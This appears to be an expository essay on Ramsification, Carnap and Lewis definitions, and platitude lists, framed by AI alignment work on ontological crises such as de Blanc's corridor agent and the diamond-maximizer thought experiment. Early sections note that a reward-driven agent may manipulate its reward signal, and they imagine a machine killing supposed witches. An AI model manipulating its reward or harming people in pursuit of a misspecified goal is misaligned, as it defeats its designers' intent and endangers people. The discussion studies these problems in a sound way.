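# Ramsification and platitude lists as a way to find out what a concept assumes about the world

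## Why anyone would check a concept for hidden assumptions

Ramsification, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is a technique for stating a theory's claims about the world without using its special vocabulary. Philosophers often combine it with a list of platitudes, the things that users of a word take for granted about its subject. They can then ask what the world would have to contain for a concept to apply to anything. Some concepts require very little, but others depend on a theory and may apply to nothing if that theory is false.

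Hidden assumptions matter in practice for anything that acts on goals, because a goal must be stated in terms of some picture of the world, and such pictures change. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine later replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the description. Its model of the world has improved, but its goal may no longer refer to anything in that model.

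### De Blanc's corridor

The temperature example comes from Peter de Blanc, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" as computer scientists do, to mean an agent's model of its environment. A utility function gives each state in that model a number, higher for the states the agent should prefer. If the agent replaces the model, the function can't be applied until somebody translates it to the new model's states. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

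One solution is to define the goal over the agent's sensory input, which keeps the same form whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works this way and always seeks more of its reward signal. De Blanc found this solution unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

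De Blanc proposed instead to map the new model's states to the old model's, and to give each new state the value of the old state, or mixture of old states, that it maps to. The map may depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have nearly identical structures, the map should match them nearly exactly. A program searches for two maps, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. For example, translating a starting state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. The program measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates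 another, and tries to minimize the total.

De Blanc tried this on a small case. An agent believes it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The translated goal gives the rightmost square a value of 1 and every other square 0, which agrees with intuition.

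De Blanc called the method ad hoc, restricted to a certain class of models and impractical for large ones. Another limitation is that it always produces a translated utility function, because the map gives every new state some counterpart among the old ones and de Blanc set no level of mismatch at which the program should report failure. This does no harm in the corridor example, since a longer corridor still has a right-hand end. But a goal about something that never existed would also get a translation, which might reward whatever happens to occupy a similar position in the new model.

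### The diamond maximizer

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, later returned to the problem under the name "ontology identification". Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed it among open technical problems in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to find the ontology in which a goal is stated inside a model of the world, and what kinds of model make this possible.

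*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) works through the example of a machine built to produce diamond. Its programmers have an atomic model of physics but no nuclear physics. They label its training examples by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that identifies atoms in the machine's model of the world. The machine then develops nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but nothing of the type the tool looks for, so the tool may find no carbon anywhere. In that case, every outcome the machine rates as likely scores the same, and its choices can be affected only by the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere in its universe. A person who discovered nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms are atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and would carry on making diamond.

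A longer treatment appeared by early 2016 on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The article, *ontology identification*, describes an agent with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis it can form to explain the results of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer, itself built from atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer. An agent that assigns zero probability to a universe of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but doesn't care about anything made of them. In effect, the programmers unintentionally asked for diamond made from *fundamental* carbon, because they wrote the goal in terms of a physics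 in which atoms are fundamental.

All of this is a thought experiment. The article calls the missing step "utility rebinding", meaning the commonsense transfer of the goal from the old carbon atoms to the six-proton nuclei, and proposes no formula for it. Rebinding also doesn't always have a single right answer. Once an agent knows about neutrons, it can ask whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon for making diamond. Nobody could have asked that question in the old theory, and the old goal doesn't determine the answer.

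New physics is also an extreme case, and the article predicts that the trouble will start much earlier, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took a similarly broad view in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He described gains in capability as changes, presumably improvements, in a system's model of the world, and said that extending concepts through such changes is at "the very center" of alignment.

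### Round things and ghosts

After people learned about protons, the word "diamond" still referred to the same real stones. Many concepts are even less at risk from new physics. To call a plate round is to say that its edge is about the same distance from its centre all the way around. Plates will still be round whether we discover that they are made of clay, atoms or quantum fields.

A ghost is the spirit of a dead person that remains among the living and can make itself felt. If nothing of a person outlives the body, the word "ghost" applies to nothing, although the creaking stairs that people blamed on ghosts are still real. Believers and unbelievers understand the word equally well but disagree about whether ghosts exist.

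The same difference shows up in people's goals. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis, describes a devout Christian who helps the poor, goes to church every Sunday and chooses an occupation acceptable by biblical standards. Then she stops believing in God. She can still justify helping the poor by a moral theory of the common good, but going to church to worship God is much harder to justify without her old belief. A physics student who takes a first course in quantum mechanics fundamentally revises their picture of matter, but usually keeps the same friends and the same taste in music. The damage to a goal therefore depends on whether the goal relied on the part of the theory that turned out to be false, and the size of the change in theory is a poor guide to it.

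Pärnpuu also describes a hypothetical case in which a concept has no counterpart in the newer theory. Somebody in the Middle Ages, convinced that witches cause disease, builds a machine to eradicate disease by eradicating witches. The machine kills as many as it can, but disease does not fall. "Carbon atom" in the old physics corresponds to "nucleus with six protons" in the new, but "witch" does not correspond to "bacterium" in a comparable way. Pärnpuu calls goals of this sort warrantless.

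The diamond-making machine should reword its goal and continue. The witch-hunting machine should stop, because there are no witches and its victims never fitted the description, though its makers' wider aim of reducing disease is still good. If the diamond maker treated its problem like the witch hunter's, it would abandon a sound goal, and if the witch hunter made the reverse mistake, it would go looking for the nearest thing to a witch.

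A blanket rule does not settle which treatment a concept should get. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that people who discover what a valued thing is made of should, by default, go on valuing it. The article openly presents this as a recommendation about values, since an agent that stopped valuing the thing would be just as consistent. The default works for diamond, but it helps much less with witches, because people discovered that witches never existed.

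### The terms and the five steps

Philosophers had a method for laying out what a concept assumes well before anyone applied the question to machines. Nolan (2005), in *Platitudes and Metaphysics*, traces it to David Lewis's 1970 paper "How to Define Theoretical Terms". Lewis applied it to words for mental states in 1972, and a loose group of philosophers went on to use it for colour, free will, causation and moral value. Their programme became known, at first derisively, as the "Canberra Plan". Lewis and the Canberra planners built the method to analyse concepts, by finding the thing in the scientific picture of the world that behaves as, say, beliefs or colours are supposed to. Using the method to audit an agent's goals came later. De Blanc cites only Hutter's work on AIXI but arrived at something similar, a map that ignores labels and identifies each state purely by its place in a pattern.

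A *platitude* is a claim about a subject that ordinary or expert users of its term take for granted. Platitudes about ghosts might include that every ghost was once a living person, that ghosts haunt particular places and that walls do not stop them. People can accept a platitude about something without believing that it exists. Nolan's example is that people can recognize that God would have created the universe if God existed, whether or not they think God exists.

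A *T-term* is a term whose meaning the platitudes are supposed to explain, in this case "ghost". An *O-term* is any term that people understood before the platitudes were introduced, such as "wall", "place" or "person". It need not name something observable.

The *role* is the pattern of relations that the platitudes assign to whatever the T-term names. For "ghost", the role is roughly that of something that was once a living person and now lingers in a place and passes through walls. A *realizer* is a thing or property that fits the role. The realizer for "diamond" is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. As far as anyone knows, "ghost" has no realizer.

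A *theoretical commitment* of a concept is a claim about the world that must be true, or nearly true, for the concept to apply to anything. For "ghost", one such claim is that something of a person survives death. The *descriptive core* is the part of the role that would still pick something out if we dropped the doubtful theoretical claims. "Diamond" has a large core. If we drop the claim that atoms have no parts, the rest of the description still picks out the stones in the jeweller's window. If we drop survival after death from "ghost", we might be left with "whatever makes the stairs creak at night". That description picks out timber shrinking as it cools, which hardly anyone would call a ghost.

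Auditing a concept takes five steps. The first is to collect the platitudes that use the term. The second is to separate those that define the concept from those that only report what people happen to believe about the thing. The third is to Ramsify, which means joining the platitudes into one statement and replacing the term with a variable, leaving only the claim that something satisfies them all. The fourth is to search the best available theory of the world for a realizer, meaning something that satisfies that claim. The fifth is to decide whether something fits, something comes close enough, or nothing does, in which case the concept applies to nothing.

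It is unclear whether these steps can separate a concept's core from its commitments. The fit is often inexact, and somebody then has to decide which platitudes matter most, which Nolan describes as "more of an art than a science". The audit also starts from what people take for granted, so it has to expose assumptions that those same people have no reason to notice. The programmers in the diamond story, for example, would never have listed "atoms are fundamental" as a doubtful assumption, because for them it was simply physics.

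The other question is whether a learned system could audit its own concepts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a fuller copy of the diamond article, distinguishes two ways of failing to specify diamond. Under "unknown substrate", nobody knows what diamonds ultimately consist of. Under "unknown representation", people know what diamonds are but cannot find them in the agent's model of its environment. A philosopher who audits "ghost" can write the platitudes as sentences and argue about them, but a system that learned its concepts from data may hold no such sentences, and it would first have to work out which part of its model to examine.

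## How Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis separate a theory's claim from the meaning of its terms

A theory that introduces a new word usually has to explain the word as well as make a claim about the world. Suppose a child who has never heard the word "ghost" is told that at least one ghost exists, that every ghost makes a noise and that every ghost is in the house. If the theory is true, the child has learned something about the house and also how to use the word. To find out what the concept assumes, we need to separate the claim about the world from the explanation of the word. Frank Ramsey found the main tool for this in 1929. In the 1950s Rudolf Carnap used it to split a theory into a factual part and a part that only explains words, and David Lewis later turned the split into a way of defining those words.

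### The Ramsey sentence

The three claims about ghosts make a convenient miniature theory. It leaves out most of what people believe about ghosts, including that they are spirits of the dead, which keeps the logic short. The T-term is "ghost", and the O-terms are "makes a noise" and "is in the house". Joining the claims with "and" gives a single sentence, the theory's *postulate*, which we can write as

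T(t, o)

where t is the T-term, or the whole list of T-terms if there are several, and o is the list of O-terms.

To form the *Ramsey sentence*, we replace each T-term with a variable and put "there is something such that" in front:

∃x T(x, o)

"Ghost" is a general word, so the variable here stands for a property. The Ramsey sentence of the ghost theory is "There is a property that something has, and everything that has it makes a noise and is in the house."

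The Ramsey sentence is equivalent to the claim that something in the house makes a noise. If there is such a property, then whatever has it is a noisy thing in the house. Conversely, if something in the house makes a noise, such as a creaking stair, then "being a noisy thing in the house" is a property of the required kind, and the Ramsey sentence is true.

The Ramsey sentence no longer contains the word "ghost", but it has the same consequences as the postulate among O-sentences, which are sentences without T-terms. If ghosts fit the description, then something fits it, so the postulate implies the Ramsey sentence and everything that follows from it. Conversely, suppose that an O-sentence S follows from the postulate, and that the Ramsey sentence is true. Then something fits the description, and we can let the T-term name that thing. This makes the postulate true, so S is true too. But S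 does not contain the T-term, so its truth does not depend on what we let the term name, and S was true already. S therefore follows from the Ramsey sentence.

The proof assumes that the T-term serves only to name something in the postulate, and that the postulate is false if the term names nothing. "Children fear ghosts" does not fit this assumption, because children can fear things that do not exist. Such a sentence has to be left out of the postulate, however obvious it is.

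We also have to Ramsify the whole theory at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains that Ramsey compared a theory's sentences to those of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which are not complete propositions by themselves. If we Ramsify the ghost theory one sentence at a time, "Some ghost exists, and every ghost makes a noise" becomes "something makes a noise", and "Some ghost exists, and every ghost is in the house" becomes "something is in the house". Both results are true if a dog barks in the street and a chair stands in the hall, so we have lost the information that the same thing makes the noise and is in the house. For a similar reason, Ramsey measured the meaning of any further claim about ghosts by the difference it makes to the whole Ramsey sentence.

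### Carnap's two parts

Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, wanted to distinguish factual truths from analytic ones, which are true just because of what their words mean. "No bachelor is married" is analytic in this sense. The distinction was much harder to draw for scientific terms. Physicists partly explain "temperature" by a rule for measuring it with a thermometer, but such rules, together with the laws of physics, also help predict the weather. The philosopher Carl Hempel concluded that a theory's postulates can't be divided into those that give meaning and those that report facts, because the same postulates do both.

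Carnap solved the problem by splitting the theory as a whole instead of sorting its postulates. He had reinvented the Ramsey sentence and presented it as his own at a conference in 1955. In a letter to Hempel in February 1958, he admitted that he had since found it in his copy of Ramsey's book, where he had underlined it. He published the split in German that year and first presented it publicly in English in a lecture at Santa Barbara, California, in December 1959. Psillos (2000) first published the transcript of the lecture, with an introduction, in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*.

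The factual part is the Ramsey sentence. The analytic part is a conditional that philosophers now call the *Carnap sentence*:

∃x T(x, o) → T(t, o)

In words, if the Ramsey sentence is true, then so is the postulate. For the ghost theory, this means that if something in the house makes a noise, then some ghost exists, and every ghost is in the house and makes a noise.

The two parts together are equivalent to the original theory. We can infer all three claims about ghosts from "something in the house makes a noise" and the conditional that begins with it. Conversely, the three claims imply that something in the house makes a noise, and they imply any conditional that ends with them.

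Carnap called the Ramsey sentence factual because it has all the theory's O-consequences. It can't explain the T-terms, since it does not contain them. To show that the Carnap sentence has no factual content, Carnap Ramsified it too:

∃y (∃x T(x, o) → T(y, o))

The Ramsey sentence of the Carnap sentence is "There is some y such that, if anything fits the description, y does", which is a truth of logic. If something fits, choosing it as y makes the conditional true. If nothing fits, the "if" part is false and any y will do. A sentence has the same O-consequences as its Ramsey sentence, so the Carnap sentence implies no O-sentences except logical truths. Its only use is to make the T-terms name things that fit the description, if there are any.

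Read this way, the ghost theory's Carnap sentence implies that one creaking stair is enough for ghosts to exist. English speakers would reject this, because they learned the word "ghost" from a much richer set of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty in general form. On the standard account of truth, the Ramsey sentence can be true while the postulate is false. In that case the Carnap sentence is also false, so it can't be analytic. Carnap's reading works only if the T-terms get all their meaning from the postulate. That is plausible for a new word in physics, but for an everyday word it requires a list of platitudes that leaves out nothing essential to the meaning.

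Hempel and W. V. Quine objected more broadly that there was no point in marking some statements as true by meaning, because scientists can give up any statement to resolve a conflict between theory and evidence. Psillos thinks this objection doesn't apply to Carnap, who never held that analytic statements were safe from revision. Carnap drew the distinction within one language at a time, and a radically new theory needs a new distinction. Creath (2012), in *Analyticity in the theoretical language*, instead questions whether Carnap had good reason to give theoretical language its own account of analyticity.

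### Winnie's rival splits

Carnap's split may not be the only one possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* lists three of its properties: the theory implies both parts; the parts together are equivalent to the theory; and the factual part has all the theory's observational consequences, while the analytic part has none except logical truths. In 1970 the philosopher of science John Winnie showed that more than one split has these properties.

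We can easily construct a rival for the ghost theory by keeping the Ramsey sentence and replacing the Carnap sentence with a longer rule: if something in the house makes a noise, the three claims about ghosts are true, and if nothing does, there are no ghosts. Together with the Ramsey sentence, this rule also entails the whole theory. It has no O-consequences of its own, because we can always make it true by choosing what to call a ghost. But it is not equivalent to the Carnap sentence, which leaves open what "ghost" applies to in a silent house.

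Winnie restored uniqueness by adding a fourth condition, observational vacuity. Roughly, the analytic part must add no O-consequences even when we combine it with other consequences of the theory. The longer rule fails this test. The theory implies that some ghost exists, and that claim alone implies nothing about noises. Combined with the longer rule, however, it implies that something in the house makes a noise. The Carnap sentence passes because it is compatible with ghosts in a silent house.

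Someone auditing a concept needs the clause "if nothing fits, there are no ghosts" to conclude that the concept applies to nothing. Winnie's condition rules this clause out, but Lewis put a clause of this kind back.

### Lewis's detective

Carnap's O-terms were words for observable things, such as "blue" and "warmer than". Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, used "O-term" more broadly for any word already understood. He doubted that any part of language is reserved for reporting observations. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, recommend Button and Walsh's mnemonic, in which T stands for "troublesome" and O for "okay". Lewis's broader definition makes the method useful outside physics, since people can explain a troublesome word about minds or morals using any words they already understand.

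Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates the method with a murder at a country house. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names used this way, and know only what the detective tells them about the three. The detective could just as well have started with "There exist X, Y and Z such that", and this would have turned the story into its Ramsey sentence.

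Suppose the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The detective introduced "X" as a name for whoever played a certain part, and the evidence shows that Plum played it. Lewis thought that we deduce scientific identifications, such as that water is H₂O, in the same way, from knowing the role and what fills it. Many philosophers had instead described these identifications as optional extra laws that scientists adopt for simplicity.

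The definition behind this reasoning is

t = ιx T(x, o)

where the Greek letter iota, ι, means "the". The T-term names *the* thing that fits the description, or, if there are several T-terms, they name the members of *the* list of things that fits it. If exactly one candidate fits, the T-term names it. If none fits, the T-term names nothing, like "the moon of Venus". If two or more fit, it again names nothing, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

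Phlogiston shows why we need a separate rule for theories that nothing fits. Chemists once believed that burning materials released phlogiston, but nothing comes close to fitting their theory. Because the Ramsey sentence is false, the Carnap sentence is automatically true, whatever "phlogiston" names. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis asks whether we should then conclude that phlogiston is something we have no hope of identifying. The sensible answer is that there is no phlogiston. Lewis did allow a term to name something that comes close enough to fitting its theory, which complicates an auditor's verdict.

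A term that names nothing can still have a meaning. We understand "the moon of Venus" because we know what it would name if Venus had exactly one moon. This is awkward to express in standard logic, which assumes that every name refers to something. Lewis therefore used a system by the logician Dana Scott that permits empty names.

Defining several terms together also avoids the circularity that would otherwise defeat many definitions. Butterfield and Gomes give the example of the belief that it is raining, which leads people to pick up an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. An account of belief therefore has to mention desire, and an account of desire will probably have to mention belief. Lewis replaces both words with variables in one long sentence and looks for a pair of states that fits it.

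The disadvantage is that either all the terms name someone or none do. If Plum and Peacock did everything the detective said X and Y did, but nobody did what Z is supposed to have done, then no three people fit the story, and strictly "X" and "Y" name nobody either. The terms also name nobody if more than one trio fits. Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock is second on both lists, yet "Y" does not name Peacock, because neither list is the only one that fits.

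### The extra claim in "exactly one"

Lewis's definition makes the theory's factual claim stronger. The ordinary Ramsey sentence is true if at least one thing fits the description. Lewis's modified version requires exactly one:

∃y ∀x (T(x, o) ↔ x = y)

In words, there is something that fits, and nothing else does.

The ghost theory shows how the ordinary and modified Ramsey sentences differ. For simplicity, count two properties as the same if exactly the same things have them. Suppose a stair and a dripping tap are the only noisy things in the house. Three properties then fit the role of "ghost": one that only the stair has, one that only the tap has, and one that both have. With n noisy things, 2ⁿ − 1 properties fit, so exactly one fits only when n is one. The modified Ramsey sentence therefore means that *exactly one* thing in the house makes a noise. If a tap starts dripping in a house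 that already has a creaking stair, the ordinary Ramsey sentence stays true but the modified one becomes false.

This extra O-content comes from combining the postulate with the definition. The only O-content of the postulate alone is that something in the house makes a noise, and the definition alone implies no O-sentences except logical truths. But the postulate also implies that "ghost" names something, and under the definition it names something only if exactly one property fits. Lewis argued that the extra content belongs to the theory anyway, because people who use a new name as if it had a definite bearer implicitly claim that there is only one candidate. Sometimes the story already guarantees a single set of candidates. If X saw Y give Z the candlestick while the three were alone in the billiard room at 9:17, no other three people can fit.

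It is demanding to require that only one set of properties fit a theory. If we count properties as different even when the same things have them, a single creaking stair supplies many candidates, such as being the noisy thing in the house and being the noisy thing nearest the front door. This problem is related to Newman's objection, a general argument that Ramsey sentences can be too easy to make true.

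In 1967 Winnie published a proof that no scientific theory can have exactly one realizer. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it applied to his method. Winnie allowed the meaning of some O-terms to vary. "Bigger than", for example, could relate unobservable things in different ways, provided that it still related observable things as usual. Lewis kept the meaning of every O-term fixed, which rules out most of Winnie's alternatives. He also required only that a theory have one realizer in the actual world, even if other things could have realized it. Butterfield and Gomes add that a theory can single something out without describing it completely, so scientists can still discover much more about it.

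A longer postulate makes it less likely that several things fit, but more likely that nothing does. In the house with the stair and the tap, three properties fit the role of "ghost". If we add that every ghost was once a living person, none of the three fits.

### When several things fit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis later gave up the general assumption that theories define their terms uniquely. Carnap had never made that assumption, and in the Santa Barbara lecture his definition of T-terms deliberately left their meaning partly open.

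Carnap wanted definitions because Ramsey sentences are clumsy to use. A newspaper can report yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara in one line. Without the word "temperature", it would have to restate all the relevant physics, with perhaps twenty variables replacing the special terms, and then say that one of those variables had a certain value there yesterday. Carnap told the audience that he had found a solution only a few weeks earlier and hoped he had not made a mistake.

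Carnap's solution uses an operator invented by the mathematician David Hilbert and written with the Greek letter epsilon. The expression εx F(x) stands for some F, without specifying which. The operator's only axiom is that if anything is F, then εx F(x) is F. Carnap's example was a number *a* that stands for some member of the set 1, 2 and 3. We know that *a* is not 4, but we cannot learn from any fact or calculation whether *a* is 1.

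Carnap then defined the T-terms by

t = εx T(x, o)

Hilbert's axiom implies that if anything fits the description, then t fits it. This is the Carnap sentence, which now follows from a definition. In the house with the stair and the tap, "ghost" stands for one of the three properties that fit the description, but nothing determines which. Carnap regarded this indeterminacy as an advantage, because physicists will want to add postulates later that make their terms more specific. For example, the tap is in the kitchen downstairs, so adding the postulate that every ghost is upstairs leaves only the stair's property.

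The method does worse when nothing fits. Hilbert's axiom then places no condition on what εx F(x) stands for, and the usual treatment assigns it an arbitrary object, so "phlogiston" would again name something. An auditor who uses epsilon definitions therefore has to check separately whether the Ramsey sentence is true.

Leitgeb (2023), in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, extends Carnap's idea by Ramsifying the theory of meaning. Standard semantics assumes that a language has one intended interpretation, which assigns things to its words, and defines truth as truth on that interpretation. Leitgeb doubts that the facts about the world and how people use words always determine only one interpretation. He calls an interpretation admissible if it agrees with all these facts, and replaces "the intended interpretation" with a variable. The resulting theory, Ramsey semantics, claims only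 that there is at least one admissible interpretation, and that truth is truth on that interpretation.

Leitgeb takes one of his examples, the word "mass" in Newton's physics, from the philosopher Hartry Field. Newton's word could have named either of two quantities in modern physics. Relativistic mass is an object's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, while proper mass leaves out the energy of motion. Each makes some of Newton's central claims true, but neither makes all of them true, and Field saw no fact that favours either. If the two quantities fit equally well, then by Lewis's rule Newton's word names nothing. The sentence "an object's mass stays the same when it speeds up" is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass. Under supervaluationism, a popular alternative, a sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible interpretation, so this one is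 neither true nor false. In Ramsey semantics it is either true or false, although no fact determines which.

Leitgeb prefers this result because it preserves ordinary logic. Supervaluationists have to accept that "A or not A" can be true when neither A nor "not A" is. In Ramsey semantics one of the two is always true, because a single interpretation gives every sentence a truth value. The drawback is that some sentences are true even though no fact makes them true.

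### What an auditor gets from the split

An auditor can examine a theory's claim separately from the meaning of its terms. The Ramsey sentence states everything the theory claims about the world without using the troublesome word. The Carnap sentence, or a definition that replaces it, gives a rule for using the word. People who disagree about whether ghosts exist can share the rule for "ghost" and disagree only about the Ramsey sentence.

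The Ramsey sentence combines all of a theory's claims into one, so it is false if any of them fails. Its form doesn't show which claims are doubtful, or which we could drop without changing what we are talking about. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, treats this as the central difficulty in defining a term by a theory, because it is hard to see what could settle which of the theory's claims belong in the definition.

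The choice of which claims go into the postulate can decide whether a term applies to anything. Suppose a house contains one creaking stair, no other noisy things and no spirits, and we add a fourth claim to the ghost theory, that every ghost is the spirit of a dead person. If this claim is part of the postulate, nothing in the house satisfies the postulate, so "ghost" applies to nothing. If the first three claims define the word and the fourth is only a further belief, "ghost" applies to the stair and the further belief is false. People can accept the same four sentences and still disagree about which version is right. The logic works equally well on both versions, so someone has to decide beforehand which claims to include.

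Ramsification also leaves the O-terms unchanged, and these can contain assumptions too. For example, if we replace only "diamond" with a variable in the definition that the machine's programmers used, "carbon atom" remains in the Ramsey sentence as a term that everyone supposedly understands, and the assumption that atoms are fundamental stays hidden. To expose it, we would have to treat "atom" as a T-term too and write down what the programmers assumed about atoms.

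## Collecting the platitudes

Someone has to collect the claims about a subject before deciding which of them belong in the postulate. This can be fairly easy for a scientific term, because a textbook or paper usually sets out the theory that introduced it, but nobody wrote down a theory that introduced "pain" or "ghost". Philosophers have proposed several ways to list the claims for such words, and different lists can lead to opposite conclusions about the same concept.

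### Lewis's common-knowledge test

For words about the mind, Lewis proposed collecting all the platitudes we can think of about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. One such platitude is that someone who is thirsty and sees a glass of water tends to reach for it. He also included platitudes that classify one state as a kind of another, such as that toothache is a kind of pain.

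A claim stays on the list only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If every nurse on a ward has noticed that patients complain of more pain on Mondays, but each thinks nobody else has noticed, it is not common knowledge. Lewis chose this test because he thought that the meanings of words are common knowledge, and he wanted the platitudes to supply those meanings.

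Lewis adopted the working hypothesis that mental words such as "belief" and "pain" mean what they would have meant if a prehistoric genius had invented them as terms in a theory to explain behaviour. He called the story of the genius a myth, and admitted that he had not tested the hypothesis. His one piece of evidence was that the platitudes about the mind have a "strong odor of analyticity", as we would expect if they gave the words their meaning.

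A list of everything that is common knowledge would include much that has nothing to do with meaning. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* gives the example that a person's nose is typically smaller than their foot. Everyone knows this and knows that others know it, but it hardly helps to define "nose".

The test also excludes too much when a concept may be empty, because people can only know what is true. Chemists once thought that a fluid called caloric was responsible for heat. One platitude about caloric is that it passes between two bodies if and only if heat does. Nobody can know this, since there is no caloric. Nolan therefore suggests, as with his example of God, that competent users need only recognize that the claim would be true if caloric existed. Where a group shares an assumption that may be false, he prefers to speak of "common belief". An auditor should still leave the condition "if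 caloric existed" out of the postulate, because the Ramsey sentence is supposed to test whether anything of the kind exists.

### Strict and generous lists

Philosophers disagree about how much a list should contain, often without noticing. Nolan describes a range of conceptions. On a strict conception, a platitude is central to what it is to be the thing in question. In the extreme case, denying a platitude shows that a person does not understand the word, as denying that bachelors are unmarried would. On a generous conception, the list includes most of what people believe about the topic, or at least most of what they find obvious.

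Very few claims pass the extreme version of the strict test. Nolan asks what a person has to believe to classify things competently as cats, and it is hard to think of much. A strict list may therefore be too short to single anything out.

Even an official definition may fail to be strictly true. Physicists once defined momentum as mass times velocity, and regarded this as a definition, not a discovery. In relativity, an object with mass m and speed v has momentum

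mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the result is almost exactly mv, but at 87% of the speed of light it is about twice as much. Physicists did not conclude that momentum does not exist. The new quantity is still conserved, and it explains the observations that led people to talk about momentum in the first place. Nolan concludes that we tend to overestimate the importance of any single platitude. He still thinks that platitudes limit what a word can apply to, since momentum could not have turned out to be a kind of cat.

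A short list can also be too strict. Frank Jackson, one of the leading Canberra planners, held that our concept of being the same person over time requires something more than continuity of body and mind, and that nothing meets this requirement. Nolan points out that this commits Jackson to the view that no person exists at more than one time. Jackson recommended switching to a similar concept that does apply to something.

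Any one claim matters less on a generous list. Psychologists will probably find exceptions to many of the things we believe about beliefs and desires, but on the generous conception these states exist as long as enough of the claims are true. But a long list may contradict itself. Many people find it plausible that an action is not free if past events determined it, that a random action is not free either, and that any action not determined by past events is random. They also think that some actions are free. These four claims can't all be true. If the postulate includes all four, we can tell that its Ramsey sentence is false without examining any actions. Nolan considers such conflicts useful, because we may notice them only when we list the platitudes together, and then we have a reason to revise one.

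### Recovering a theory from verdicts

Nobody has written out our everyday theory of the mind in much detail. For example, we can't state a general rule for when a weaker motive will win over a stronger one, although we often have a good idea of what our friends will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* therefore separates the platitudes about the mind that people endorse from the capacities they use to predict and explain behaviour.

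In letters from 2005, published as *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories* (Jackson, Mason and Stich), Jackson held that folk psychology is implicit in how people sort cases. He rejected the view, which he attributed "more or less" to Lewis, that it is simply the platitudes people assent to. He compared it to grammar. English speakers can tell that "the cat sat on the mat" is a good sentence and "cat the mat on sat" is not, even if they can't state the rules. Grammarians work out the rules by studying these judgments, which is hard work but doesn't require brain science.

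Philosophers use the same procedure, often called the method of cases, for other concepts. They describe a possible case, ask whether the word for the concept applies to it, then change the details and ask again to find the pattern behind the answers.

People's judgments about cases may conflict with the platitudes they would have listed. Someone might say that you know a thing if you believe it, it is true and you have good reason to believe it. Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, describe a case that challenges this answer. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief meets all three conditions, yet many people say that he only believes that Jill drives an American car and doesn't know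 it, presumably because he is right by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who made such examples famous in 1963.

An auditor who trusts the list will say that Bob knows, while one who trusts the verdicts will add a clause about luck, which hardly anyone would have thought to mention before hearing the story. Jackson's method gives priority to the verdicts, but he accepted that some of them are mistakes, like a tired speaker's approval of an ungrammatical sentence.

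Collecting verdicts suits an informal version of the Canberra Plan better than a formal one. Raatikainen (2020), in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, distinguishes the formal version, which depends on Ramsey sentences, from the informal one, which describes a role in ordinary words and looks for whatever plays it. An informal planner might say that pain is whatever is caused by tissue damage and causes wincing, moaning and avoidance, and then ask neuroscientists what that is. The formal version needs complete sentences, so a formal planner has to turn the pattern of verdicts into claims before Ramsifying them.

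Assumptions can get lost at this stage. Mason and Stich reminded Jackson of the linguist Noam Chomsky's complaint that traditional grammar books are incomplete, and that readers fill the gaps with their own feel for language. A list of platitudes can have the same fault. If its readers supply a missing assumption without noticing, the assumption will not appear in the Ramsey sentence, and nobody will check it.

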